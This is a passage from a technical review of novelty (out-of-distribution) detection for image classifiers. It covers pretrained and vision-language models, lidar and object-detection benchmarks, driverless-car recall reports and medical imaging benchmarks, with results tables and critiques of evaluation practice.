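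The same thing happens with real images. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows, networks that compute a density directly, on photographs of celebrities and used CIFAR-10 as the novel set. The models that fitted the faces worst detected novel images poorly, but beyond a certain point, models with a better fit detected them less well. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did fairly well on iNaturalist's wild species but failed badly on textures, which are supposed to be far from the training data. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which carries over to almost any picture.

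Density also depends on details unrelated to novelty. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures the breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, though both are known. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale also changes the density of every picture and can change which of two pictures has the higher density, whereas the ratio in Bayes' rule stays the same.

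Some researchers have instead tried to measure whether an input is typical. In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 100 from it. A test based on this distance would flag the origin as novel, but a test based on the average of the 10,000 coordinates would not. The known data alone don't determine which test to use.

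### Assumptions about where novelty falls

That choice of test assumes something about how new things will differ from known ones, as every method in this section must. In outlier exposure and the extra class, the choice of outliers determines the assumption. SONA assumes that new objects will appear in familiar surroundings, which describes near novelty well, but the method still depends on what the generator can draw. Augmentation assumes that certain changes never matter. A network that has learned to ignore changes of colour will recognise a lion in poor light, but it may also ignore the one feature that distinguishes a new species of butterfly.

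These assumptions can be worth making. Someone building a nature app for a coast with sea lions can guess that fur seals will turn up, and photographs of fur seals would make excellent training outliers. But with enough of those photographs, the app could have a label for fur seals instead. The harder cases are species that nobody thought to include, and the broad pretraining that Li and colleagues recommend at least doesn't depend on a few specific guesses.

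## What large pretrained and vision-language models change

Most developers now build an image classifier by adapting a pretrained network, one already trained on a large, general collection of images, to their own classes. A lion-and-tiger classifier built this way starts with features for spots, hooves and fins, whether or not it needs them to tell its two classes apart. If detectors miss novel inputs close to their training data because ordinary training never builds the right features, pretraining should help a great deal.

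In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued that large vision transformers could detect near novelty well if developers fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images of the known classes. Ren and colleagues found that year that switching to a fine-tuned pretrained transformer raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 74.9% to 94.4% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. In 2022, Vaze and colleagues, who built SSB-hard, reported that novelty detection tends to improve with a classifier's ordinary accuracy. Together, these findings suggested that the gap between near and far novelty would close by itself as classifiers improved.

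By late 2026, the largest models have almost closed the gap on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K most detectors still do clearly worse on near novelty than on far novelty.

### Accuracy and the kind of pretraining

The link with accuracy depended on the detector. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MSP's miss rate fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. When they used each network's best detector instead, this trend disappeared. The networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well, however accurate they were. BiT, a pretrained network, outperformed all of them with the ViM score, although its accuracy was only 82%.

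Li and colleagues found a similar limit with MSP alone. Across 54 models, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, models of similar accuracy differed widely on ImageNet-OOD, and the pretraining data accounted for much of the difference.

More pretraining data did not always improve novelty detection either. In the NINCO study, five networks were among the most accurate but detected novelty surprisingly poorly. One had been trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, and the other four were CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared transformers of the same size, using relative Mahalanobis distance as the detector. The one pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels detected novelty clearly better than those pretrained as part of CLIP, even one with an extra round of training on 12,000 ImageNet classes.

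The results don't explain the ranking. One possible reason is that ImageNet-21K has separate labels for many species, and more than half of NINCO's classes are species, while a caption such as "a seal on the beach" requires less detail. If so, the ranking could differ on a test made up of tools or furniture.

### Larger models trained without labels

DINOv2 is a family of transformers that learn from unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues froze a DINOv2 network, trained a single linear layer on top of it to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and compared it with a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. DINOv2 was more accurate and detected novelty better in every test, whether the novel images were near to or far from the training data, and whether or not the test included corrupted and restyled pictures.

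This is consistent with the argument that training without labels can discard the differences a detector needs, because that argument applies only when the training task doesn't depend on them. A large network that has to tell apart a huge variety of pictures probably needs most of those differences, and the linear layer, trained with labels, then picks out the relevant ones.

Li and colleagues tested how much larger models improve novelty detection, using twelve models up to ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 network. On ImageNet-OOD, a linear probe on that network fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with labelled novel examples. They attribute this error to features that are the same for known and novel images, and say it shrinks extremely slowly as models grow. Because the figure comes from a linear probe, it is an estimate of the lowest possible error, not a proven bound.

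Practical detectors are much further from perfect. With MSP, ViT-G/14 missed 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images at 95% acceptance, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50. On Textures, a far set, the miss rates were 48% and 66%. The best of six common detectors also remained well below the probe, and Mahalanobis distance recovered much of that difference when Li and colleagues chose its components using the novel images. So the main problem with a very large model is usually selecting the features that distinguish novel images, rather than a lack of such features.

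The most encouraging recent results come from the next generation, DINOv3. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) froze three sizes of the network and fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all known images, ignoring class labels. They scored novelty by distance from the centre of that Gaussian. The table gives AUROC, with CIFAR-10 as the known set in the first two columns and ImageNet-200 in the last two.

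| DINOv3 model | House numbers (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.7 | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Base | 99.0 | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Large | 98.3 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between the far and near sets shrank from 13.3 points to 1.3, nearly all because detection of near novelty improved. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, a second detector reached 94.3% on the large model, about the same as the fine-tuned transformer of 2021 but without fine-tuning or labels.

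On ImageNet-200, which is harder, a small ResNet-18 with MSP scores 80.4 on SSB-hard and 86.3 on NINCO, higher than the small and base DINOv3 models. Only the large DINOv3 model does better, by 6.1 points on SSB-hard and 4.5 on NINCO. Barkley and colleagues report no scores on far inputs for ImageNet-200, so their results can't show whether the gap between near and far inputs closed there too.

### Does the choice of detector still matter?

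The second detector of Barkley and colleagues, ReSCOPED, works on a different principle. It trains a small diffusion model on the features of known images. From this model it estimates the score vector $s(z)$, which points in the direction where known features become more common, and measures how fast that vector changes around $z$:

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z)\big)}$$

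For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2/d$. Almost all samples have a value near 1, while the origin has a value of 0. ReSCOPED records which values of $T$ are common among known images and flags inputs whose values are unusual. It therefore tests whether an input is typical, using features instead of pixels.

On ImageNet-200, the average scores of the two detectors differed by 9.3 points with the small DINOv3 model, 3.7 with the base model and 0.5 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features get better. That would help developers, who can't test every detector on every possible novelty. But the finding is based on only two detectors, both of which work on features, and on ImageNet it covers only one family of models.

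The choice of detector still matters a great deal for other networks. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports results for a ConvNeXt-B. GEN, which scores inputs by the spread of the softmax probabilities, reached 83.0 on near novelty and 90.0 on far novelty, while MSP reached 78.3 and 82.3. Energy reached only 64.8 on near novelty and 52.6 on far novelty, so it was close to guessing on the far sets, which are supposed to be easy. The paper introduces PLUS, which adds a second signal from the features to an existing detector. PLUS raised GEN to 85.0 and 91.9, but the gap between near and far stayed at about 7 points.

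### Class names as a classifier

CLIP can also classify pictures without any training on the known classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Its image encoder and text encoder learned from many captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To build a lion-and-tiger classifier, a developer encodes the phrases "a photo of a lion" and "a photo of a tiger". The classifier then encodes each new picture and chooses the phrase whose vector is closest. To change the known classes, the developer only has to edit the list of names.

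Write $s_k(x)$ for the cosine similarity between the picture and the phrase for class $k$. The simplest novelty score, maximum concept matching or MCM, is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the best match. This is MSP with text similarities in place of logits, as Liang and colleagues point out, so it too measures only how clearly one known class beats the others.

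In OpenOOD, zero-shot CLIP was substantially better than an ordinary transformer at detecting far novelty, but its results on near novelty were mixed. Zhang and colleagues thought it too early to draw conclusions, because most detectors don't work with zero-shot CLIP and the one designed for it was equivalent to MSP. They expected a better detector to make fuller use of CLIP's capabilities.

Results on the cleaner test sets were no better. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP handled black frames and other synthetic images well but did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. Liang and colleagues tested CLIP with the common ViT-B/16 image encoder. With MCM it scored 73.6 on NINCO and 78.3 on ImageNet-OOD, and with their own method, LogitGap, it scored 76.5 and 80.3. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 with MSP gets about 80 on NINCO.

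The number of known classes made a large difference. With only 100 known ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, MCM scored 89.8 on NINCO and 90.3 on ImageNet-OOD using the same model. A list of 1,000 class names gives a new object far more chances to match one of them well, and it is more likely to include a closely related class.

Adapting CLIP to the known classes didn't reliably help. CoOp, which replaces the fixed wording of the prompt with learned vectors, lowered the NINCO score from 73.6 to 68.8 when trained on one picture per class, and to 70.2 with four. ID-Like, which also trains on artificial outliers that resemble the known classes, scored 75.8 with one picture per class but only 71.8 with four. A developer who tunes CLIP with a few examples should therefore retest novelty detection, even if the classifier has become more accurate.

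### Adding negative labels

MCM ignores every word that isn't a known class, but CLIP can compare a picture with any word at all. NegLabel, a widely used method, adds about 10,000 negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes. Its novelty score is the share of the total that goes to the negative labels:

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{negative}} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{s_k(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j \in \text{negative}} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

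Suppose the known classes are "lion" and "tiger", $\tau$ is 0.01, and a picture of a leopard has a similarity of 0.26 to "lion", 0.27 to "tiger" and 0.31 to "leopard". With only the two known names, MCM gives the picture a novelty score of 0.27. If "leopard" is among the negative labels, the new score is 0.98. If the only negative label is "teapot", with a similarity of 0.12, the new score is practically zero.

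The example shows why negative labels help more with far novelty. NegLabel chooses words that are unlike the known labels, since a negative label too close to a known one would cause false alarms on familiar objects. This rule tends to leave out words like "leopard". A developer could add the word by hand, but would have to anticipate that leopards might appear.

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports near and far AUROC for several such methods on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test. It includes SCALE, a detector for an ordinary ResNet-50, for comparison. AdaNeg and CoEvo, the paper's own method, extend the fixed negative labels with information from the images they process during testing. LAPT tunes the prompts.

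| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE, ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| MCM | 60.1 | 84.8 |
| NegLabel | 75.2 | 94.9 |
| AdaNeg | 76.7 | 96.4 |
| CoEvo, starting from NegLabel | 75.4 | 96.5 |
| LAPT | 82.6 | 94.3 |

Zhang and colleagues were right that better detectors would improve CLIP's results. Negative labels add about 10 points on far novelty and 15 on near. But NegLabel and AdaNeg still score about 20 points lower on near novelty than on far, and both score below the ResNet-50 on near. CoEvo, like earlier methods, improves far novelty more than near, with gains over NegLabel of 1.7 points on far and 0.2 on near. When it starts from a different set of negative labels, its near score falls slightly. Only LAPT beats SCALE on the near sets, by about a point.

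The MCM result in this table doesn't fit with the others. If MCM scored 73.6 on NINCO, as Liang and colleagues found, an average of 60.1 over the two near sets would require 46.6 on SSB-hard, which is worse than guessing. The model, the prompts or the temperature probably differed between the two evaluations. Scores for vision-language detectors are therefore worth comparing only within one paper.

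### Tests where near is not harder

Not every recent result shows that near novelty is harder to detect. *ClusterMine* (2025) introduces a method that doesn't need a list of the known classes. It takes unlabelled pictures and searches a large body of text for names that fit their contents. The table compares its AUROC with that of two older methods on four test sets. NINCOv2 is a hand-picked collection with almost no known objects.

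| Detector | SSB | NINCOv2 | Textures | SUN (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.7 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 94.4 |
| NegLabel | 82.8 | 93.1 | 83.1 | 93.7 |
| ClusterMine | 86.0 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 94.7 |

All six methods in the comparison scored higher on NINCOv2, a near set, than on Textures, a far one. SSB was the hardest set for every method, perhaps partly because both halves of it are contaminated with many pictures of known objects.

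*ClusterMine* also uses Places to show how a good score can be misleading. Nearly 60% of the pictures in Places contain an object from a known class, yet MCM scored 92.3. As with Textures, MCM could score that high only if it usually ranked those pictures as more novel than ordinary known images, here at least 87% of the time. Many of its apparent successes on Places are therefore false alarms.

Vision-language papers often report results on far sets of this kind. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) improved NegLabel's average AUROC from 94.8 to 95.0 on a large CLIP model. The average covers wild species, two collections of scenes (one of them Places) and Textures. This 0.2-point gain is almost no evidence that the method is better at detecting inputs close to the training data, such as leopards.

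### Asking a model what it sees

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. For the lion-and-tiger classifier, a developer could ask "What animal is this?" and raise an alarm if the answer is neither "lion" nor "tiger". If the model answers "leopard", the system has both detected the novelty and identified the animal. A second question can direct the model to a detail. For example, asking whether the animal has external ears might distinguish an elephant seal from a sea lion when a single similarity score would not.

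The developer still has to interpret the model's answer, because "big cat" describes both a lion and a leopard. If the prompt lists the known classes, the model may choose the closest one even when none fits, and so miss the novel input again. A single answer also provides no score on which to set a threshold. To get one, the developer has to ask several times and count the answers, which takes longer, or use the probability the model gives to each reply.

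*Vision Also You Need* (2026) applies this idea in MM-OOD, a method that prompts a multimodal model over several rounds of conversation. The paper reports better results on near novelty than EOE, an earlier method in which a language model suggests names for classes that might turn up. The near tests use ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, two small groups of ImageNet classes. These tests leave little room for improvement, since Liang and colleagues found that plain MCM already scores 98.9 with ImageNet-10 as the known set and ImageNet-20 as the novel one, and 97.2 with the sets swapped. A detector could score very well on them and still accept most of NINCO's fur seals as known.

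### Recognition or detection

The web pictures used to pretrain a model almost certainly include leopards, and may include fur seals, donuts and every other class in the tests. A detector built on such a model could flag a leopard because the picture looks unlike a lion or a tiger, or because the model has learned what leopards look like. In the second case, the score measures recognition and may be a poor guide to objects that weren't in the pretraining data.

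Bitterwolf and colleagues used ImageNet-21K to test whether pretrained networks do well mainly because their pretraining data included the novel classes. Some of NINCO's classes appear in ImageNet-21K and others don't, so if this were the main reason, pretraining should have helped more with the classes that appear there. They found no substantial difference, which is evidence that pretraining builds features that carry over to unfamiliar classes. But NINCO has only 64 classes to divide between the two groups, and the test doesn't cover models trained on web images, whose contents are much harder to list.

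Li and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-OOD. Among the most accurate transformers and ConvNeXts, AUROC jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy barely changed. They attribute the jump to ImageNet-OOD's images coming from ImageNet-21K.

The two findings are compatible because pretraining exposed the networks to the two test sets in different ways. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably trained on many of the photographs in ImageNet-OOD, each with its own label. Only one of NINCO's classes comes from ImageNet-21K, so the network may have trained on the same kinds of animal but rarely on the same pictures. SSB-hard also consists of ImageNet-21K pictures, so its scores for networks pretrained on that collection are as suspect as those on ImageNet-OOD.

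Exposure doesn't guarantee detection either. The transformer that accepted nearly all of NINCO's fur seals had been pretrained with a label for them.

How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. A nature app needs to detect that a fur seal isn't on its list of labels, and it makes no difference to the user whether the underlying model was trained on images of fur seals. Exposure helps here, and the high scores are fair. They are much less informative about how well the detector would flag a newly discovered species or a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the model was trained.

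### Concepts that models don't recognise

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated what pretrained models fail to recognise. They argue that a list of known labels no longer describes what a model can recognise, so novelty has to be defined separately for each model. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, pairs 30,752 pictures with 560 phrases in seven categories, such as fictional objects, cultural items and fine-grained textures. About half of the pictures come from web searches and the rest from image generators.

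A model counts as recognising a picture if it gives the picture and the right phrase a similarity above a threshold. To set the threshold, Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and common objects, and found each picture's highest similarity to any phrase in the benchmark. About 95% of these values lie below the threshold. The test is strict, because a model can rank the right phrase first and still give it a similarity below the threshold.

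All 37 CLIP-type models recognised fewer than 80% of the pictures and fewer than 60% of a harder subset of 14,285. On the harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 48.4% for 2022, fell to 41.1% for 2023, and was 52.4% for 2025.

The figures for the harder subset probably understate the models' ability. Luo and colleagues used one CLIP model to select pictures with low similarity to their assigned phrase. This selects difficult pictures, but also pictures that a web search returned for the wrong phrase. The initial manual check removed only unusable files. Pictures from web searches make up 62% of the harder subset, compared with 48% of the full set.

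One of their side experiments, relevant to exposure, used photographs of pets as the known set. The AUROC for flagging the benchmark's pictures as novel was 83.0 for the full set and 83.1 for the harder subset, although all 37 models recognised fewer pictures in the subset. A model's ability to recognise the novel object therefore made no visible difference to whether the detector flagged it. This is plausible because the score compares a picture only with the names of pets. The result might not hold for negative labels, which work by finding a name that fits the picture better, or for novel objects that resemble the known ones more closely than these do.

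The "time-lagged" category, which covers concepts affected by change over time, comes closest to testing models on new things. Between the 2024 and 2025 models, recognition in this category rose on both sets of pictures, while it fell in five of the other six categories. Newer training data could explain the rise. But the category isn't limited to things that appeared after a model's training data was collected, so its results can't separate things the model never saw from things that are just rare.

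A stricter test would use photographs of objects first made after the training data were collected. It would pair each one with an older object that is also missing from the label list and resembles the known classes about as closely. If a detector flagged the older objects much more often, the likely reason would be that the model had seen such objects in training.

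## The unfamiliar things that driving and medical systems meet

A novelty detector for a self-driving car has to locate an object as well as determine whether it is unfamiliar. A bucket on the road may cover a few dozen pixels of an otherwise ordinary street scene, so it would hardly change a novelty score for the whole frame. Researchers therefore score smaller units, such as single pixels, boxes around objects, or the points measured by lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses.

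How much it matters that detectors miss inputs close to their training data depends on what a system meets in use. Ahmed and Courville argued for testing with related classes on the basis of plausible uses rather than a count of real inputs. Newer benchmarks from driving, medicine and marine biology, along with recall reports for driverless cars, give a better idea of the inputs that systems meet.

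### Pixels and lidar points

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point. Each has its own logits, so scores such as MSP and the maximum logit work as they do for whole images. Many newer networks also divide the scene into masks, each covering a region of one class. RbA, a method designed for these networks, gives the highest novelty score to regions that no mask covers.

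SegmentMeIfYouCan, a camera benchmark from 2021, has two main test sets, one of 100 pictures from the web and one of 382 frames of objects that researchers placed on streets. Most earlier tests of this kind used only camera images, so Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) built a lidar benchmark in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. They used a car with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar to record chairs, buckets, surfboards, a computer monitor and other objects on the road. They chose objects that don't appear in the training data, even in its catch-all categories for debris and miscellaneous objects. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences with such objects and came across the objects in the other two on public roads.

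The table gives the results for four methods as percentages. The ensemble compares three separately trained networks. The "extra class" method trains the network to recognise unlabelled parts of the training scenes as a separate class.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 86.7 | 5.2 | 16.8 |
| Extra class | 86.0 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| Maximum logit | 84.5 | 1.0 | 26.1 |
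| RbA | 66.4 | 0.8 | 24.0 |

Precision is the share of flagged points that belong to an unfamiliar object, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. Average precision is low here because only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a typical scan are unfamiliar. An ensemble threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar points also flags 58% of the ordinary ones. In a scan with 50 unfamiliar points, that would mean about 48 correct alarms and 58,000 false ones.

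The last column counts an object as found if the flagged region overlaps it well enough. The maximum logit finds the most objects, but the published scores imply that it also reports about 89 false objects for each real one, compared with about 12 for the ensemble.

These rankings differ from those for cameras, so a team choosing a lidar detector can't rely on camera results. Nekrasov and colleagues note that the maximum logit outperforms an ensemble on SegmentMeIfYouCan's images, and RbA was among the best methods for images before they adapted it to lidar.

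The networks often labelled large unfamiliar objects as pedestrians or vehicles. In one scan, a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty. Lidar records mainly shape, and most of the objects in STU return fewer than 50 points on average, so an object unrelated in meaning can look much like a known one. Nekrasov and colleagues also attribute the errors to the familiar surroundings, since a network has learned to associate roads with vehicles.

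These 2025 baselines do not limit what detectors can achieve in late 2026. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) both introduce methods designed for lidar and test them on STU. Both also test on SemanticKITTI, an older collection of driving scans, in which catch-all classes such as "other object" count as novel. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, a typical "other object" is a bench, a rubbish bin or an advertising post. A car passes far more of these objects than surfboards, although these objects are usually beside the road rather than on it.

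### Boxes around objects

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and gives the box a label. It typically starts with about 1,000 candidate boxes and discards those with low confidence. The novelty detector scores only the boxes that remain, so its chance of flagging an unfamiliar object is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{flagged}) = P(\text{boxed}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{boxed})$$

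If the network draws boxes around 10% of unfamiliar objects and the novelty detector flags 90% of those boxes, the system catches 9% of the objects. AUROC measures only how well the detector separates unfamiliar objects from familiar ones among the boxes the network draws.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that the standard benchmark for this task hid the first factor. A network trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, drew no boxes in 59% of the pictures in one novel set, and the published scores excluded those pictures. In another picture, the network missed camels but reported a car that wasn't there. A detector that rejected the imaginary car would get full credit, even though the system had missed the camels.

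Montoya and colleagues' own benchmark counts the unfamiliar objects themselves. Its 7,767 pictures come from two general photo collections, and the researchers checked them by hand for known objects. The known sets are Pascal-VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, and BDD100k, which has driving scenes. For Pascal-VOC, near pictures show things related to the known classes, such as zebras (for horses), foxes (for dogs) and laptops (for televisions), and far pictures show other things. For BDD100k, the researchers call all the novel pictures "farther" because, as measured with CLIP, these pictures are even less similar to driving scenes than the far pictures are to Pascal-VOC.

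On the near pictures, the methods flagged about 14% of the unfamiliar objects on average. On the farther pictures, methods that use the logits flagged about 3%, and methods that use only features flagged about 9%. The networks were more likely to draw a box around near objects, but also more likely to label them as a known class. They drew no box around most of the far and farther objects.

AUROC reflected almost none of the detectors' failure to find objects. On one network trained on driving scenes, a score based on hidden features reached AUROCs of 96.6% and 97.7% on the two farther sets, even though methods of that kind found only about a tenth of the objects.

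When a network classifies whole pictures, unfamiliar inputs are usually harder to detect if they are close to the training data. When it draws boxes around objects, a fox is easier to find than a camel because the network already detects things shaped like dogs, but the fox is also easier to mistake for something known. The pictures farther from the training data are a poor guide to driving because they are ordinary photographs, and few resemble the view from a car. A network trained on streets may miss a sofa partly because its training data included no living rooms. STU is more realistic because its objects lie on real roads.

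### Familiar objects in unusual forms

In the United States, makers of driverless cars report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In two of the best-documented cases, driverless cars encountered familiar kinds of vehicles moving in unfamiliar ways.

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car at first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software predicted that the rear section would follow the hidden front section as if the front were still moving forward, so the car braked too late. Cruise described the fault as an inaccurate prediction of the bus's movement and updated the software on all 300 affected systems two days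 after the crash.

On December 11, 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) again attributes the crashes to motion prediction. The software could mispredict the path of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and didn't follow directly behind the one towing it. Nobody was injured, and the recall covered 444 systems.

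Neither report shows what a novelty detector would have done. A detector that checked single images could easily have accepted the bus, since both sections were visible at first and buses are common in San Francisco. The unusual part was a sequence of events over a few seconds. The pickup's angle was visible in any single frame, so a detector could more plausibly have flagged it, but one that had learned to recognise pickups from every side might also have accepted it.

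Perception played a larger part in a third case. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision. Two of them were that the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how harmful it would be to hit, and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road surface. Poles are very common on streets, and this one was unusual mainly because it stood within the boundaries of the road. The car could have detected the pole without a novelty alarm, but it also had to classify the pole correctly as something it must not hit.

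More recent recalls involve other kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a failure on faster roads, where a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross and slow down without stopping. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes would have added little, because the car had already detected the danger.

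Waymo issued a recall in July 2026 after several incidents on freeways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Zoox, another robotaxi company, issued a recall in July because smoke could confuse its cars (Campbell, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, 2026).

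Most of these cases don't fit the division into near and far novelty, because they involved no new classes. Buses, pickups, poles and police officers are ordinary things for a driving system to recognise. They were unfamiliar because of how they moved, where they stood or what they meant for traffic. A benchmark that adds new classes would leave out nearly all of these cases.

Recalls are also a biased sample, because they leave out unfamiliar objects that a car handled safely or missed without consequence. They are good evidence that familiar things in unusual forms cause trouble, but they don't show how often cars meet such things compared with new kinds of object.

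### Three medical benchmarks

Medical images allow more controlled tests. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) adapted OpenOOD to medicine with three benchmarks, each named after the dataset it treats as known. In MIDOG, the classifier separates dividing cells in stained tumour tissue from look-alikes and from everything else. In PhaKIR, it names the instrument in a frame from a gallbladder operation, or reports that there is none. In OASIS-3, it uses brain MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition.

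| Known set | Covariate-shifted | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | other scanners | other tumour types, some from dogs | cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains |
| PhaKIR | smoke from burnt tissue | other instruments and operations | bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3 | another scanner or type of MRI | strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | heart and abdomen |

In OpenMIBOOD, unlike in the full-spectrum test, detectors should flag covariate-shifted images. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training sets are often too small for a classifier to cope with such shifts. They also count CT scans as near novelty for a classifier trained on MRI. The scans show the same patients with the same diagnoses, but the classifier can't be expected to work on them.

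They tested 24 post-hoc detectors. The table gives near AUROC for seven of them.

| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 |

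Detector rankings on natural images don't carry over to medical images. Mahalanobis distance on the final features scored about 21 points below MSP on the near sets for ImageNet-1K, but 25 points above it on average across the three medical benchmarks. In general, detectors that use features did better on medical images, and those that use logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet. ViM, which uses features and logits, came closest to doing well on both kinds of image.

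Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that known medical images may form more compact groups in feature space because they vary less than ordinary photographs and medical classifiers usually have few classes. The small number of classes could also explain why the logits do so badly, since the classifier has to place even a stroke scan somewhere between "Alzheimer's" and "normal". The classifier's outputs for the "normal" class were nearly identical on stroke scans and known scans.

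In PhaKIR, the classifier's confidence was clearly misplaced. It averaged 79% when the classifier labelled an instrument in a known picture "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Detectors that rely on the logits or probabilities averaged an AUROC of only 34% on those pictures.

Far novelty wasn't reliably easier to detect either. On PhaKIR, 19 of the 24 detectors scored lower on the far sets than on the near ones. One reason is that the classifier confidently labels pictures of bowel polyps "no instrument". Only ten of the thousand polyp pictures contain an instrument, so this label is usually correct, even though the pictures show the wrong organ. Whether this counts as a detector failure depends on whether the system must identify the operation or only detect instruments.

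### What the leading medical detector responds to

The method in the top row of the table measures Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and learns how much weight to give each layer from labelled examples of known and novel images. Gutbrod and colleagues took those examples from the same collections as the test images, so the detector could learn which layers distinguish each collection. A hospital couldn't provide such examples for a disease it had not foreseen, so the result doesn't show that the method solves near novelty.

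The detector also depends heavily on changes in how the images were made. It detected one near set in MIDOG almost perfectly, but that set came from a different species, scanner and institution. It performed considerably worse on a set from the same scanner and institution that differed only in tumour type. The early layers it uses respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which a new scanner can easily change.

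Of the MIDOG sets, the one with only a new tumour type comes closest to a clean test of near novelty, but the labels make it hard to interpret. The classifier's task is to find dividing cells, whatever tumour they come from. If it still recognises a dividing cell in the new tumour type, an alarm would discard a correct answer. Gutbrod and colleagues count the new tumour type as a semantic shift because the type of cell has changed, even though the answer the user wants may be the same.

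The brain scans come closer to the case of a disease missing from a diagnostic classifier's training data. The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* reports that ViM reached an AUROC of 98.2% on scans with strokes and 97.0% on scans with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Mahalanobis distance on the final features reached 94.7% and 93.8%. However, the stroke and glioma scans come from different collections than the known scans. ViM also scored 98.8% on the covariate-shifted scans, which show no new disease, so its high scores may reflect where the scans came from rather than the diseases in them.

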